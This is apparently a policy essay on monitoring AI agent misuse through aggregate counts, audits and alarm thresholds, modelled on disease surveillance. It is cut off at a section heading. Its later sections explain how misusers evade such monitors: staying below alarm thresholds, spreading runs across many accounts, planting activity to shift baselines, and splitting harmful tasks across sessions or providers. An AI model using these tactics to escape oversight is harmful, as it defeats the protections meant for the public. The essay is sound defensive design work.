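Random audits are more likely to catch someone who keeps breaking the rules than someone who breaks them once. If an auditor reads a random 0.25% of each day's runs and recognises every dangerous one, an account that makes ten dangerous runs a day has an even chance of being caught within about 28 days and is almost certain to be caught within a year. Someone who makes only one dangerous run has a 0.25% chance of being caught. Audits at this rate might deter a fraudster who needs thousands of runs to make a profit, but not someone who needs only one to cause a catastrophe.

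The threat of an audit appears to influence taxpayers. As the overall audit rate in the United States fell, misreporting rose on some parts of the tax return, especially those the IRS checks mainly through audits.

People report their income much more honestly when someone else has already told the IRS what they earned. According to GAO, people misreport about 1% of income that employers and others report in detail, compared with 55% of income with little or no such reporting. Those reports work because they name the taxpayer. An anonymous audit can reveal that somebody is misusing agents, but it will deter them only if the provider can link the agent's run to an account and suspend that account.

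## Disease surveillance as a model for early warning

Public health agencies also have to find a few dangerous cases among millions of harmless ones, without reading everyone's records. They usually start with anonymous counts, sample more closely where a count rises, and identify individual patients only when they have a reason to. Decades of use have shown how often such systems miss outbreaks or raise false alarms.

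### Symptoms and sewage

Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms such as cough, fever or diarrhoea before a laboratory has identified the cause. The English system has run since 2001 and analyses more than 12,000 series of daily counts, drawn from visits to family doctors and emergency departments and calls to a national health line (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019, *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*).

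The published counts contain no names, but the data behind them can be quite personal. Every morning, emergency departments in Seattle sent the health department each patient's age, sex, home postcode and main complaint (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007, *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*). Software then sorted the complaints into syndromes by keyword and counted them, much as a classifier does with agent runs.

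Wastewater surveillance tests sewage for genetic material from viruses and bacteria that people shed. One sample from a treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor, and it doesn't show who was infected.

### From baseline to alarm

Both methods need a baseline, which forecasts the normal count, and an alarm rule, which sets how far above the forecast a count must be before anyone looks into it. One of the simplest rules, C1 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), raises an alarm when today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days. If those seven counts are 8, 12, 10, 9, 11, 10 and 10, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.3, so a count of 14 triggers the alarm.

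C1 can miss a steady rise, because the rise also pushes up the baseline. If a count grows by 10% a day, it doubles in about a week, yet it is never more than 2.1 standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days. A variant called C2 skips the previous two days and uses the seven days before them as its baseline. With the same growth, the count is 3.6 standard deviations above that baseline, which is enough for an alarm.

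More complex methods use years of data to forecast each day's count from the weekday, the season, public holidays and any long-term trend. When Noufaily and colleagues tested RAMMIE, a method from England, leaving out the trend caused many more false alarms on some series that were already growing. Monitoring AI agents would present the same problem, because a rise in misuse may only reflect a rise in total use.

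The calculations in earlier sections optimistically assumed that counts vary only by independent chance. Seattle's emergency departments saw an average of 60 patients a day with respiratory illness. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 8, but the actual figure was 16, partly because visits vary by season and day of the week. A good baseline removes some of this extra variation, but it requires a long history of data, which few uses of AI agents have.

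An alarm is only the start of an investigation. English officials assess the risk behind each alarm and act on a minority of them. When they act, they may look for patients, collect samples and trace contacts.

### Sensitivity, delay and false alarms

Real outbreaks are too rare and too varied for researchers to test alarm rules on them thoroughly, so they add artificial ones to the data. Jackson and colleagues created 310 outbreaks of 5 to 50 extra cases, lasting 1 to 32 days. They added each one to real Seattle counts for four syndromes, on 183 different start dates, and set six methods to raise an average of one alert per 100 days.

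The best method, which used a three-year baseline, detected 54% of the outbreaks. C1 detected 34%. The best method's results depended heavily on how common the symptoms already were:

| Test of the best method | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| All outbreaks, syndrome with 2 cases a day | 85% |
| All outbreaks, syndrome with 60 cases a day | 28% |
| 35 extra cases on one day, syndrome with 35 cases a day | 84% |
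| The same 35 cases spread over two days | 55–74% |
| 20 extra cases on one day, syndrome with 35 cases a day | 46% |

The methods worked best on large, sudden surges, which Jackson and colleagues point out an alert doctor would probably notice anyway. This is another reason for agent telemetry to use narrow categories with low normal counts.

Noufaily and colleagues simulated both the normal counts and the outbreaks, using 16 patterns typical of English data. RAMMIE usually detected outbreaks two or three days earlier than Farrington Flexible, a method they ran on seven-day totals. But RAMMIE raised a false alarm on 4.7% of days without an outbreak, compared with 1.9% for Farrington Flexible. If all 12,000 English series behaved like the simulated ones, RAMMIE would produce about 560 false alarms a day and Farrington Flexible about 230.

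Reducing false alarms means catching fewer outbreaks early. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared detection methods using data on a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. The best method detected 60% of outbreaks in their first week when about one false alarm was allowed every 200 days, but the best result fell to 27% when only one was allowed every 1,000 days.

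### Poliovirus in London and New York

In 2022, health officials found poliovirus in sewage in London and New York. It descended from the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine that some countries still use. The weakened virus can occasionally regain the ability to paralyse people.

London had routinely tested sewage for polio since 2014 and found the virus only sporadically. Between February and November 2022, laboratories isolated it more than 100 times from sewage in the north and east of the city, although no one had developed symptoms of polio. *Community surveillance after detection of poliovirus in the environment in London* (Rowland, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK Health Security Agency responded by testing sewage in more places, offering children in London a booster dose, and running a national campaign to reach people who had missed vaccinations.

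The agency also looked for infected children. Between October 2022 and April 2023 it tested 1,251 stool samples that local doctors had collected from 1,051 children for other reasons. None contained poliovirus. The first round covered 739 children while the virus was still turning up in sewage. By the rule of three, finding no virus in that round suggests that fewer than about 0.4% of similar children were infected, if the test caught every infection.

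However, these children were probably not the ones at greatest risk. About 95% of the one-year-olds had completed their first course of polio vaccine, compared with 85% in the surrounding area. The virus may have been spreading in poorly vaccinated communities that the survey barely reached. Audits that sample only consenting AI users have the same weakness.

The sewage samples were anonymous, but the agency kept each stool sample linked to the child it came from so that doctors could follow up any infection. It did this with an ethics committee's approval and without asking for explicit consent.

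In New York, the first warning of polio in 2022 came from an unvaccinated adult in Rockland County who became paralysed. The CDC confirmed the case on July 21. New York already had stored sewage from COVID-19 monitoring, but according to *Wastewater Surveillance for Poliovirus in Selected Jurisdictions, United States, 2022–2023*, laboratories tested it for polio only after that confirmation.

Ryerson, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2*, report that 89 of 1,076 samples were positive. The earliest sample with a genetic link to the patient dated from May 23, 59 days before the CDC confirmed the case. Routine testing might have provided almost two months' warning, minus the time needed for laboratory work. Zero data retention rules out this kind of retrospective search of AI agents' activity.

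The findings helped officials decide where to concentrate vaccination. On September 9, New York declared a state of emergency, which allowed midwives, pharmacists and some ambulance staff to give the vaccine.

Sewage samples gave only a rough location. The World Health Organization recommends sampling sites that serve at most 300,000 people, but some in New York serve about five times as many. When results from large New York City sites were unclear, officials took bigger samples further up the sewer network. One sample, from a part serving Brooklyn and Queens, contained virus linked to the patient. Sampling upstream narrowed the search without identifying anyone. In the same way, a government could ask which provider, product or tool a rise came from before asking about accounts.

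Positive sewage samples could not show how many people were infected, and a single one might have come from a visitor. Ryerson and colleagues therefore still consider vaccination and reports of individual patients with sudden paralysis more important than sewage tests for preventing paralytic polio.

### Detecting an unknown pathogen

Metagenomic sequencing can find a new virus that a targeted test, such as one for poliovirus, would miss, because it reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample and compares them with known organisms. It differs from a targeted test roughly as clustering differs from a classifier. Like clustering, it has difficulty with rare things, since most of the genetic material in sewage is unrelated to human viruses.

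Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined data from four sewage studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. They calculated how much sequencing a laboratory would need to collect 100 fragments of a virus before it had infected a given share of the population. The table gives the resulting cost per site per year, with ranges that reflect differences between the studies:

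| Virus and method | Before 1% of people have been infected | Before 0.01% have been infected |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to norovirus, all material sequenced | $52,000–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| Similar to the COVID-19 virus, all material sequenced | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Similar to the COVID-19 virus, with probes that pick out listed viruses | $69,000–$101,000 | $69,000–$287,000 |

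In a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 infections and 0.01% is 100. Probes make early detection far cheaper, but they target a set list of viruses and may make it harder to notice one that isn't on it. The costs in the first two rows differ partly because people shed much more norovirus into sewage. Some common respiratory infections leave so little trace that sequencing under-represents them, as *What is the functional reach of wastewater surveillance for respiratory viruses* found in Louisville, Kentucky. Some kinds of agent misuse would also show up less clearly in a count than others, so a problem could be large even when its count is low.

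Greater sensitivity can help less if results arrive late. The American biosecurity group SecureBio, which sequences sewage with several partners, reported in March 2026 that the partnership had detected a single measles case among more than a million people. It did not know how many other cases the system had missed. In August, SecureBio said results usually took 14 days from sampling and announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to reduce that to three. If infections double every three days, they grow about 25-fold in 14 days but twofold in three.

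Other methods sometimes detect a disease sooner than sewage sampling. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) modelled three ways to detect a new disease: sampling the environment, monitoring people with wearable sensors, and watching for symptoms. Environmental sampling improved detection the most for a pathogen like the original COVID-19 virus, but its advantage shrank when the pathogen spread faster or caused symptoms in more people. Statistics on agents would likewise help most in detecting misuse that stays hidden for a while, and least in detecting attacks that victims notice immediately.

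### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from Google searches. *Social media* recounts that Google compared 50 million common queries with CDC figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and built its model from the 45 that matched best. The estimates came out one or two weeks before the official figures and at first appeared to be 97% accurate.

According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. In the 2012–13 season, it greatly overestimated flu and put the peak three weeks late. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

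Part of the explanation is that searches are only a proxy for illness. People also search for flu when it is in the news or when they have another illness with similar symptoms. A count of agent runs flagged by a classifier has the same weakness. After a widely reported AI attack, thousands of students and security staff might ask agents to explain or reproduce it, and the count would rise even if nobody planned a new attack.

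Google Flu Trends became much more useful with regular correction. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, adjusted its estimates each week using the previous three weeks of official and Google figures. This reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. For agents, the correction could come from regularly auditing a small random sample of flagged runs to see how many are really dangerous.

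### Acting on an alarm

A highly specific finding can still leave officials unsure what to do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a contractor found parts of the COVID-19 virus alongside apparently synthetic material in American sewage and could not rule out something malicious. The contractor's report reached health officials just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and did not explain how the contractor had collected the sample. It took several days and urgent expert advice to establish that the material was laboratory contamination.

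In 2024, signs of H5 bird flu in sewage set off expensive investigations at several American sites. The source turned out to be milk processing plants and water from washing farm vehicles. The Center for Health Security therefore recommends that officials decide beforehand what action to take at each level of concern, who has the authority to take it, and how quickly to act.

Both countries still have programmes to build on. The CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) was still reporting flu, COVID-19 and RSV in October 2026. The US president's budget also requested money for Biothreat Radar, a metagenomic system meant to deliver results within 24 hours. However, *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that American states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion meant for pandemic response since the start of 2025. The UK is developing a metagenomic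 programme called mSCAPE. *Notes from the Field* (Huseynov, Saxentoff et al., 2025) reports that sewage tests in the UK and four other European countries found vaccine-derived poliovirus in 16 cities in late 2024, although nobody in those countries was known to have fallen ill.

### Tiers for AI agents

London's response had three stages. Sewage gave an inexpensive anonymous signal, the stool survey looked more closely at one area, and doctors would have followed up any infected child by name. A government could organise early warning about AI agents in a similar way, with an extra check on the classifier before anyone widens the search:

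| Tier | Trigger | Permitted action | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine counts | None; always on | Providers publish protected daily counts, and auditors check a small random sample | Noisy totals and the classifier's error rate |
| Checking the alarm | A count is three standard deviations above its forecast | The provider rereads some of the flagged runs and checks whether its classifier has changed | Whether the rise is real |
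| Narrower sampling | The provider confirms a rise in misuse | For 14 days, independent auditors read more runs in that category, without account names; providers fix safeguards and warn likely victims | How the misuse works and which products it affects |
| Identified cases | Auditors find a run that shows a serious crime or continuing harm | The provider suspends the account; a court decides whether to reveal its owner | Records of that account only |

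The 14 days and the three standard deviations are starting points that a government would have to adjust as it learned how often each trigger was wrong. Without the time limit, the extra sampling would tend to become permanent. Each action also needs its own legal basis, so that officials who watch the counts cannot order a provider to name someone.

Suppose a classifier flags an average of 400 runs a day for probing hospital networks, with a standard deviation of 40, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, or 520. A new attack technique appears in 20 runs on the first day and grows by 30% a day. After a week it accounts for about 125 runs, which would bring the total on an average day to roughly 525, just enough to trigger the alarm.

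If the provider then rereads 50 of that day's flagged runs at random, about 12 will use the new technique. A random audit of 250,000 out of 100 million runs would have only a 27% chance of including even one run that uses it. The alarm therefore lets the provider find the technique while reading far fewer people's runs.

False alarms would do relatively little harm at this stage. If the counts followed a bell curve, watching 1,000 such categories would produce between one and two false alarms a day, and the provider would reread fewer than 100 runs because of them. If officials could demand names as soon as a count rose, each of those false alarms could expose hundreds of people.

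The system would also need a way to report single catastrophic events directly. In polio surveillance, American doctors report suspected cases of sudden paralysis without waiting for a statistical alarm, which is how New York discovered its outbreak. For agents, the individual reporting described in the section on statistical noise would serve this purpose.

### Where the analogy holds

The comparison with disease works best for a technique that spreads among many users. For example, a forum user might post a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, and others might copy and adapt it. A count of these uses can then rise well before most of the harm has happened, giving early warning of much more to come. A faulty update to a popular agent would look more like food poisoning, with many cases at once and no spread from user to user.

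In both situations, the response can protect a whole group without identifying individuals. Health officials in London offered vaccines to whole groups of children because they didn't know who was infected. A provider could similarly block the shared prompt or withdraw the faulty update for all its customers.

Agent counts could also be available sooner than sewage test results, since the data is digital from the start. They would need to be, because a prompt can spread around the world in hours. The people who check alarms would have to be available at night and on holidays.

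### Where agents are different

A single agent run might be catastrophic, whereas a single infection rarely is. A pathogen also multiplies within each person and spreads to others, so a surveillance system has more to detect as time passes. A dangerous agent run adds only one to a count and may never be repeated.

This difference matters more than sensitivity. In the earlier example, with 100 million runs a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an even chance of an alarm required about 960 extra dangerous runs. That is about one run in 100,000, a smaller share than the 0.01% of people in the sewage calculations. But those 960 runs could be an entire attack, while a disease that has infected 0.01% of a city is still at an early stage.

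Sewage also provides a kind of privacy that agent data lacks. Waste from many homes mixes in the pipes before anyone takes a sample, so no official or company has to examine one person's waste. For AI providers, a classifier in sealed hardware that releases only totals comes closest to this, but users have to trust its design rather than rely on physical mixing.

Identification also serves a different purpose for AI agents. Doctors wanted to find an infected child partly to help that child, and most parents would welcome the call. An investigator who identifies the owner of a dangerous agent may want to prosecute them, so the owner has a strong reason to avoid discovery. This calls for stronger legal protection than a health survey needs, and makes owners much less likely to cooperate voluntarily.

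Ryerson and colleagues note that sewage tests miss homes that are not connected to a public sewer, and providers' counts would similarly miss agents that people run on their own hardware. An attacker may use private hardware to avoid being counted, whereas households don't usually choose septic tanks to avoid polio testing.

Unlike a natural pathogen, an engineered one might be designed to evade detection, and SecureBio plans to have specialists attack its own detection system to look for exploitable gaps. People who misuse AI agents can also adapt to avoid detection, with far less effort than it takes to redesign a virus. In the hospital example, an attacker who knew that about 120 extra runs in a day would trigger the alarm could avoid it by making 60 a day for a month.

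## Many accounts, divided tasks and planted activity

Besides staying below the alarm threshold, a single attacker who knows how the statistics work can pose as thousands of users, plant activity that distorts the counts, or divide a dangerous project into parts that each look harmless. Countering these tactics usually requires knowing which accounts or runs belong together, and aggregate telemetry is designed to work without that information.

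### One actor with thousands of accounts

The best evidence on coordinated accounts comes from illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own AI model on the answers of a competitor's. This takes a huge number of requests, and spreading them over many accounts makes them harder to notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) give these figures for campaigns against Claude:

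| Companies that Anthropic holds responsible | Fraudulent accounts | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | More than 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 |

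OpenAI has also faced model distillation coordinated across many accounts. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes activity that began in early July 2026, and The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 accounts were involved. OpenAI says it bans thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

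These are only the accounts that the providers caught. AI companies have more money than most criminals, but smaller groups can rent access from the same proxy services, which resell it through accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic found one service running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation with other customers' requests. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts averaged about six requests a day each, which would be unremarkable for an ordinary user.

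Contribution limits apply to accounts, so someone with ten accounts can add ten to a count that allows one per user. This makes an attacker who spreads activity over several accounts easier to detect. In the earlier example, a person who made 10,000 dangerous runs from one account had a 0.27% chance of setting off the alarm, but the same runs spread over ten accounts would set it off 99% of the time. Extra accounts do help someone who wants to make an activity look more widespread than it is. They also weaken the privacy of honest people, because someone with separate accounts for work and home has a total epsilon of 2 when the provider promises 1.

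A suppression threshold of 50 accounts is meant to ensure that each published group includes many people, but one person may control all 50 accounts. Random audits also lose much of their deterrent effect when an attacker uses a different account for each run, because suspending the account an auditor finds leaves the others working.

One account can also serve many people. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model. The number of accounts can therefore be far higher or far lower than the number of people involved.

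### Planted activity

Someone with many accounts can cause a false alarm by sending requests that a classifier will flag. In the hospital example, the provider flagged an average of 400 runs a day and the alarm threshold was 520, so 120 planted runs would be enough on an average day. The provider would reread some of them and might find that they did describe attacks on hospitals, even though nobody intended to carry one out. After several false alarms, officials might raise the threshold or stop paying attention.

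Planted activity can also raise the baseline. Suppose it slowly lifts the average from 400 to 500 flagged runs a day, which raises the threshold from 520 to 620. If the planting then stops, a real attack can add 220 flagged runs on an average day before it reaches the threshold, instead of 120. A baseline that uses only recent weeks is easiest to move this way.

Differential privacy gives some protection against planted activity, because it limits how much any one account can change the result. But ten accounts acting together can raise the probability of an alarm from 0.1% to 99%, as in the earlier example.

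Totals are easier to manipulate when each device adds its own noise, and stronger privacy makes the problem worse. At an epsilon of 1, a device rigged to answer yes every time counts as about 1.6 people after the statistician corrects for the noise. At an epsilon of 0.1, which gives stronger privacy, it counts as more than ten.

Research on monitoring individual users provides some evidence that planted activity works. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a detector that compresses a user's history into a short summary. The detector became less accurate when harmless sessions diluted the history and when an attacker flooded it with duplicates. They propose keeping a checklist of the harmful components that each user has obtained. Once a component is checked off, harmless sessions don't remove it and duplicates don't count again. But this method links sessions by user ID and assumes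 that nobody spreads the work over several accounts.

### Tasks divided into harmless parts

An attacker can give an AI model one small piece of a project at a time and combine the results elsewhere. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets. A separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic discovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

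Brown and colleagues had a weaker AI model plan an attack and hand out ordinary-looking engineering tasks to stronger agents. On a set of difficult security exercises, the weaker model solved none alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which reads each agent's work separately, caught only about 20% of these attacks, but it caught almost all attacks that were divided into steps within a single session.

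Isak and Dressman compared ways of requesting the same two harmful projects from nine models. The attacker obtained at least half of the required components in 18.7% of attempts when one request covered everything, 26% when the parts were requested one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part was requested in a separate session. Dividing the work made little difference for at least two of the models.

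Some attackers divide tasks between different companies' models. Anthropic describes a network of fraudulent dating apps that used Claude to chat with victims and used other companies' models for the remaining work. The Chinese AI company Zhipu sent security problems to another American company's model and had Claude grade the answers.

Nobody knows how common divided tasks are. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since it began public reporting in 2024. These included Russian-language users who asked for help with separate steps of building malicious software after OpenAI's models refused direct requests. But providers publish selected cases rather than rates, and they see little sign of a task that has been divided successfully. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious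 uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates, such as translating text or modifying code, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

Aggregate telemetry may miss a dangerous task that is divided into harmless-looking parts. If a classifier labels each of 20 parts harmless, the count of dangerous runs doesn't change. Secure aggregation across several providers can't correct this, because it only adds up counts that already omit those parts.

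### Why the parts need a link

Better analysis of requests cannot always detect a harmful task divided among several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three accounts that each request one piece of a harmful program. The accounts might belong to three programmers with unrelated projects, or to one attacker who will combine the answers. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, software that uses only those records cannot distinguish them.

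The provider can still stop the attack by refusing one essential piece to everyone who asks for it. Suppose *D* innocent users request the piece with the fewest innocent requests, and the provider is willing to refuse *B* of them on average. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs, Sun and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − *B*/*D*.

If 50 innocent users want the piece and the provider will refuse five of them, the attacker succeeds at least 90% of the time.

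Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 artificial hacking tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of software. They allowed a policy to refuse at most 1% of the innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On types of task that were new to the policies, every policy that stayed within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, and all of them on the second. Even a policy with exact information about what each request provided had to refuse 22% of the innocent requests in the main test to stop every attack.

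Account history can help stop attacks. When innocent users had familiar accounts and attackers used new ones, a policy could stop every attack while refusing only 0.8% of innocent requests. However, attackers who could retry would succeed 37% of the time with two attempts at each piece of a divided task, and 92% of the time with sixteen.

Brown and colleagues had more success because the parts of their attacks resembled each other. Their monitor groups similar activity from different accounts and sends a group to a language model for review once enough weak signs of misuse accumulate. It detected attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, but its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Their tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, far fewer than the 10 million harmless runs per dangerous run in the earlier example.

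Providers look for links between accounts outside the text. Anthropic connected accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other companies' observations. In one campaign, this evidence led to specific researchers. A provider could use such links to merge accounts before counting them and still send the government only totals. But the links can be wrong. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so treating all traffic from the same proxy network as one actor's would have merged three companies.

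### Private set intersection between providers

If an attacker divides a task between two providers, each has only some of the evidence. Private set intersection lets the providers find entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. The Canadian method for finding internet addresses that contacted several institutions is a version of this technique for more than two parties.

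Suppose both providers have the same payment card on their lists of suspicious accounts. They convert the card number to 5, and calculate with remainders after division by 23:

1. Provider A raises 5 to its secret power, 3. The remainder is 10, which it sends to provider B.
2. B raises 10 to its own secret power, 7, and gets 14.
3. B also raises 5 to the power 7, gets 17 and sends that to A.
4. A raises 17 to the power 3 and also gets 14, so the cards match. A card that converted to 6 would have given 4.

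Real systems use far larger numbers, so neither company can work backwards from what it receives. The secret powers are needed because a company that received card numbers scrambled by a public formula could scramble every possible card number with the same formula and look for matches.

Matching can remove many false flags. Suppose two providers each have 50 million users, with 20 million people using both, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of its users. Each provider has 50,000 false flags, but if the mistakes are independent, only about 20 people will be on both lists. The real number would be higher because some people, such as security researchers, are likely to look suspicious to both providers.

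This works only if both providers have already flagged the account. If every part of a divided task looks harmless, they would have to compare all their users, which would reveal who uses both services. An attacker can also use a different card and email address with each provider. The providers could instead compare the systems that agents are working on, since accounts with no details in common may be attacking the same hospital. They would then have to distinguish attackers from the hospital's own staff and contractors.

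Private set intersection limits who learns an identity, but using it to match accounts requires both providers to already hold the same identifying detail. Only matching by target is a real alternative to relying on identity, because it can connect activity without a record of who was behind it.

### Pseudonyms that expire

A provider can replace each account number with a code computed from the account number and a secret key. If it changes the key every week and destroys the old one, an analyst can join an account's runs within a week but can't use the codes to join them across weeks. This would expose a task that someone divided among several sessions on one account, while making it harder to track a user's activity over a year.

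An attack that continues past the end of a week appears under two codes. Codes that last 14 days, with a new set starting every seven, would keep any attack of up to eight days together under at least one code. But each run would carry two overlapping codes, and anyone who saw both could follow an active user from one period to the next indefinitely. The provider would therefore have to keep the two sets of records apart.

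Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose pseudonyms that don't rely on expiry. An agent's owner signs up with an independent registry and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a licence plate, it means little to the companies the agent deals with, but the registry can trace it to the person or organisation responsible. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process after the agent has caused harm.

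In other identity systems, "pairwise" means that each company sees a different code for the same user. This stops companies from linking their records about an innocent user, but it also stops them from connecting the parts of an attack, which only the registry could do.

The registry makes this proposal a form of traceable identity with restricted access. A weekly code whose key is destroyed is a weaker form of it, since the code identifies an account only temporarily, but someone who opens 5,000 accounts gets a separate code for each.

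### One account per person

A one-per-person credential would address that problem. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a person's documents once and confirms that the person doesn't already have a credential. The person's device creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside.

To open an account, the device proves to the provider that it holds a signed secret, without revealing the secret or the signature. It also computes a code from the secret and an agreed label. The same secret and label always give the same code, so the provider notices if someone tries to open a second account. The choice of label determines what others can join:

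| Label | What the code can join |
|---|---|
| Provider's name and the week | One person's activity at one provider during that week |
| Provider's name | One person's activity at one provider for as long as the credential lasts |
| The week | One person's activity at all providers during that week |
| The same fixed word everywhere | Everything the person does at any provider |

Either label that names the provider would make contribution limits and suppression thresholds apply to people instead of accounts, so planting 120 runs under a limit of one per user would take 120 people. But neither would connect the parts of a task divided between providers. The weekly label shared by all providers would connect them, but it would also make everyone's activity linkable for a week. The fixed word would create a permanent number for each person, and a single email signed with their name could reveal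 that everything else under that number was theirs.

Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials, payment and request rate limits among the possible remedies, but they tested none of them. Credentials would probably make fraud more expensive without ending it. If people sold theirs for $20 each, 5,000 would cost $100,000, which may be too much for a petty criminal but not for a company copying a leading AI model. People without identity documents could lose access. Businesses would need separate rules because one company may legitimately run thousands of agents. Those rules would also have to account for shell companies, such as the one Anthropic reports MiniMax used to run a proxy service.

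Of the three techniques, this comes closest to an alternative. The issuer has to know who someone is, but if the system works as designed, nobody has records linking the credential to an account, so the account isn't traceable. If the credential used the fixed word as its label, it would be closer to a national identity number without a name.

### Stolen and borrowed agent identifiers

Agent identifiers have some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model on a customer's account. An agent identifier tied to the stolen key would have pointed investigators to the company it was stolen from.

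An identifier can also lead to an intermediary instead of the person who made the request. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude through a network of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could trace the requests to those accounts, but the customers who wrote them probably didn't know that Claude was answering. Proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities could register agents under false identities too, unless the registry checked identities better than the providers do.

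Agents are especially hard to tell apart because software is easy to copy. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to keep track of agents that split into different versions, make identical copies or merge. If a copy includes the secret key that proves the agent's identity, other companies can't tell it from the original. An owner who discovers that a copy was stolen can cancel the key, but this also stops every legitimate copy that uses the same key.

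## Agents that no provider reports on

The methods described so far depend on a company that runs the AI model and can label what agents do with it. An attacker can avoid these methods by downloading a model and running it privately. Statistics on customers also omit AI companies' own test agents, some of which broke into real organisations' systems in 2026.

### Who can see a run

Whoever runs the model receives everything the agent reads and writes. The websites and tools that an agent uses see only the requests it sends them, as Chan and colleagues point out. The table combines their account with the commercial arrangements that Stein and colleagues describe:

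| Where the model runs | Example | Who can read the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own application | ChatGPT | Provider |
| Provider's API | Duolingo Max, a language-learning app that uses GPT-4 | Provider, unless technical protections prevent it, and the app's developer |
| Cloud company that hosts another developer's model | Mistral Large on Microsoft's Azure | Cloud company and the app's developer |
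| Rented servers | A company running a downloaded model on Amazon Web Services | The company that rents the servers |
| Privately owned hardware | A person running a downloaded model at home | The owner |
| AI laboratory's internal systems | OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model | The laboratory |

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. When a cloud company hosts such a model, it can still label and count agent runs just as OpenAI can. But on rented servers and private hardware, the only person able to report a dangerous run may be the one responsible for it. Stein and colleagues add that private hosts would be small and scattered, making it hard to collect data from them at scale.

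### How much use the reports would miss

Gateways, which route software developers' requests to a choice of AI models, provide some evidence of how quickly open-weight models are spreading. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows open-weight models' share of tokens on the company's gateway rising from 11% in April to 29% in June. Vercel reported 36% for July, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a record 62% for August 22.

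If a government had collected reports only from companies with closed models, its coverage of Vercel's traffic would have fallen from at most 89% in April to at most 38% on that day in August. Adding the companies that host open-weight models would have closed most of this gap.

Gateway figures leave out people who open ChatGPT or Claude directly, so gateway customers are not typical users. The results also depend on whether usage is measured in tokens or requests. On another gateway, OpenRouter, the five models that processed the most tokens in June were all open-weight, but Business Standard (2026) reports that open models did not lead in requests. Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of revenue.

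Price probably explains much of the shift. In July, open-weight models processed 36% of Vercel's tokens for about 9% of the spending, so their tokens cost, on average, less than a fifth as much as those of closed models. A government should therefore not treat switching to an open-weight model as a sign of guilt.

These gateway figures don't measure how many agents people run on their own hardware. Researchers can scan the internet for self-hosted AI servers, but they will find only those that accept outside connections. A careful attacker would block such connections. Download counts don't help much either, because someone who downloads a model once may run it a million times or not at all.

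### A head start of a few months

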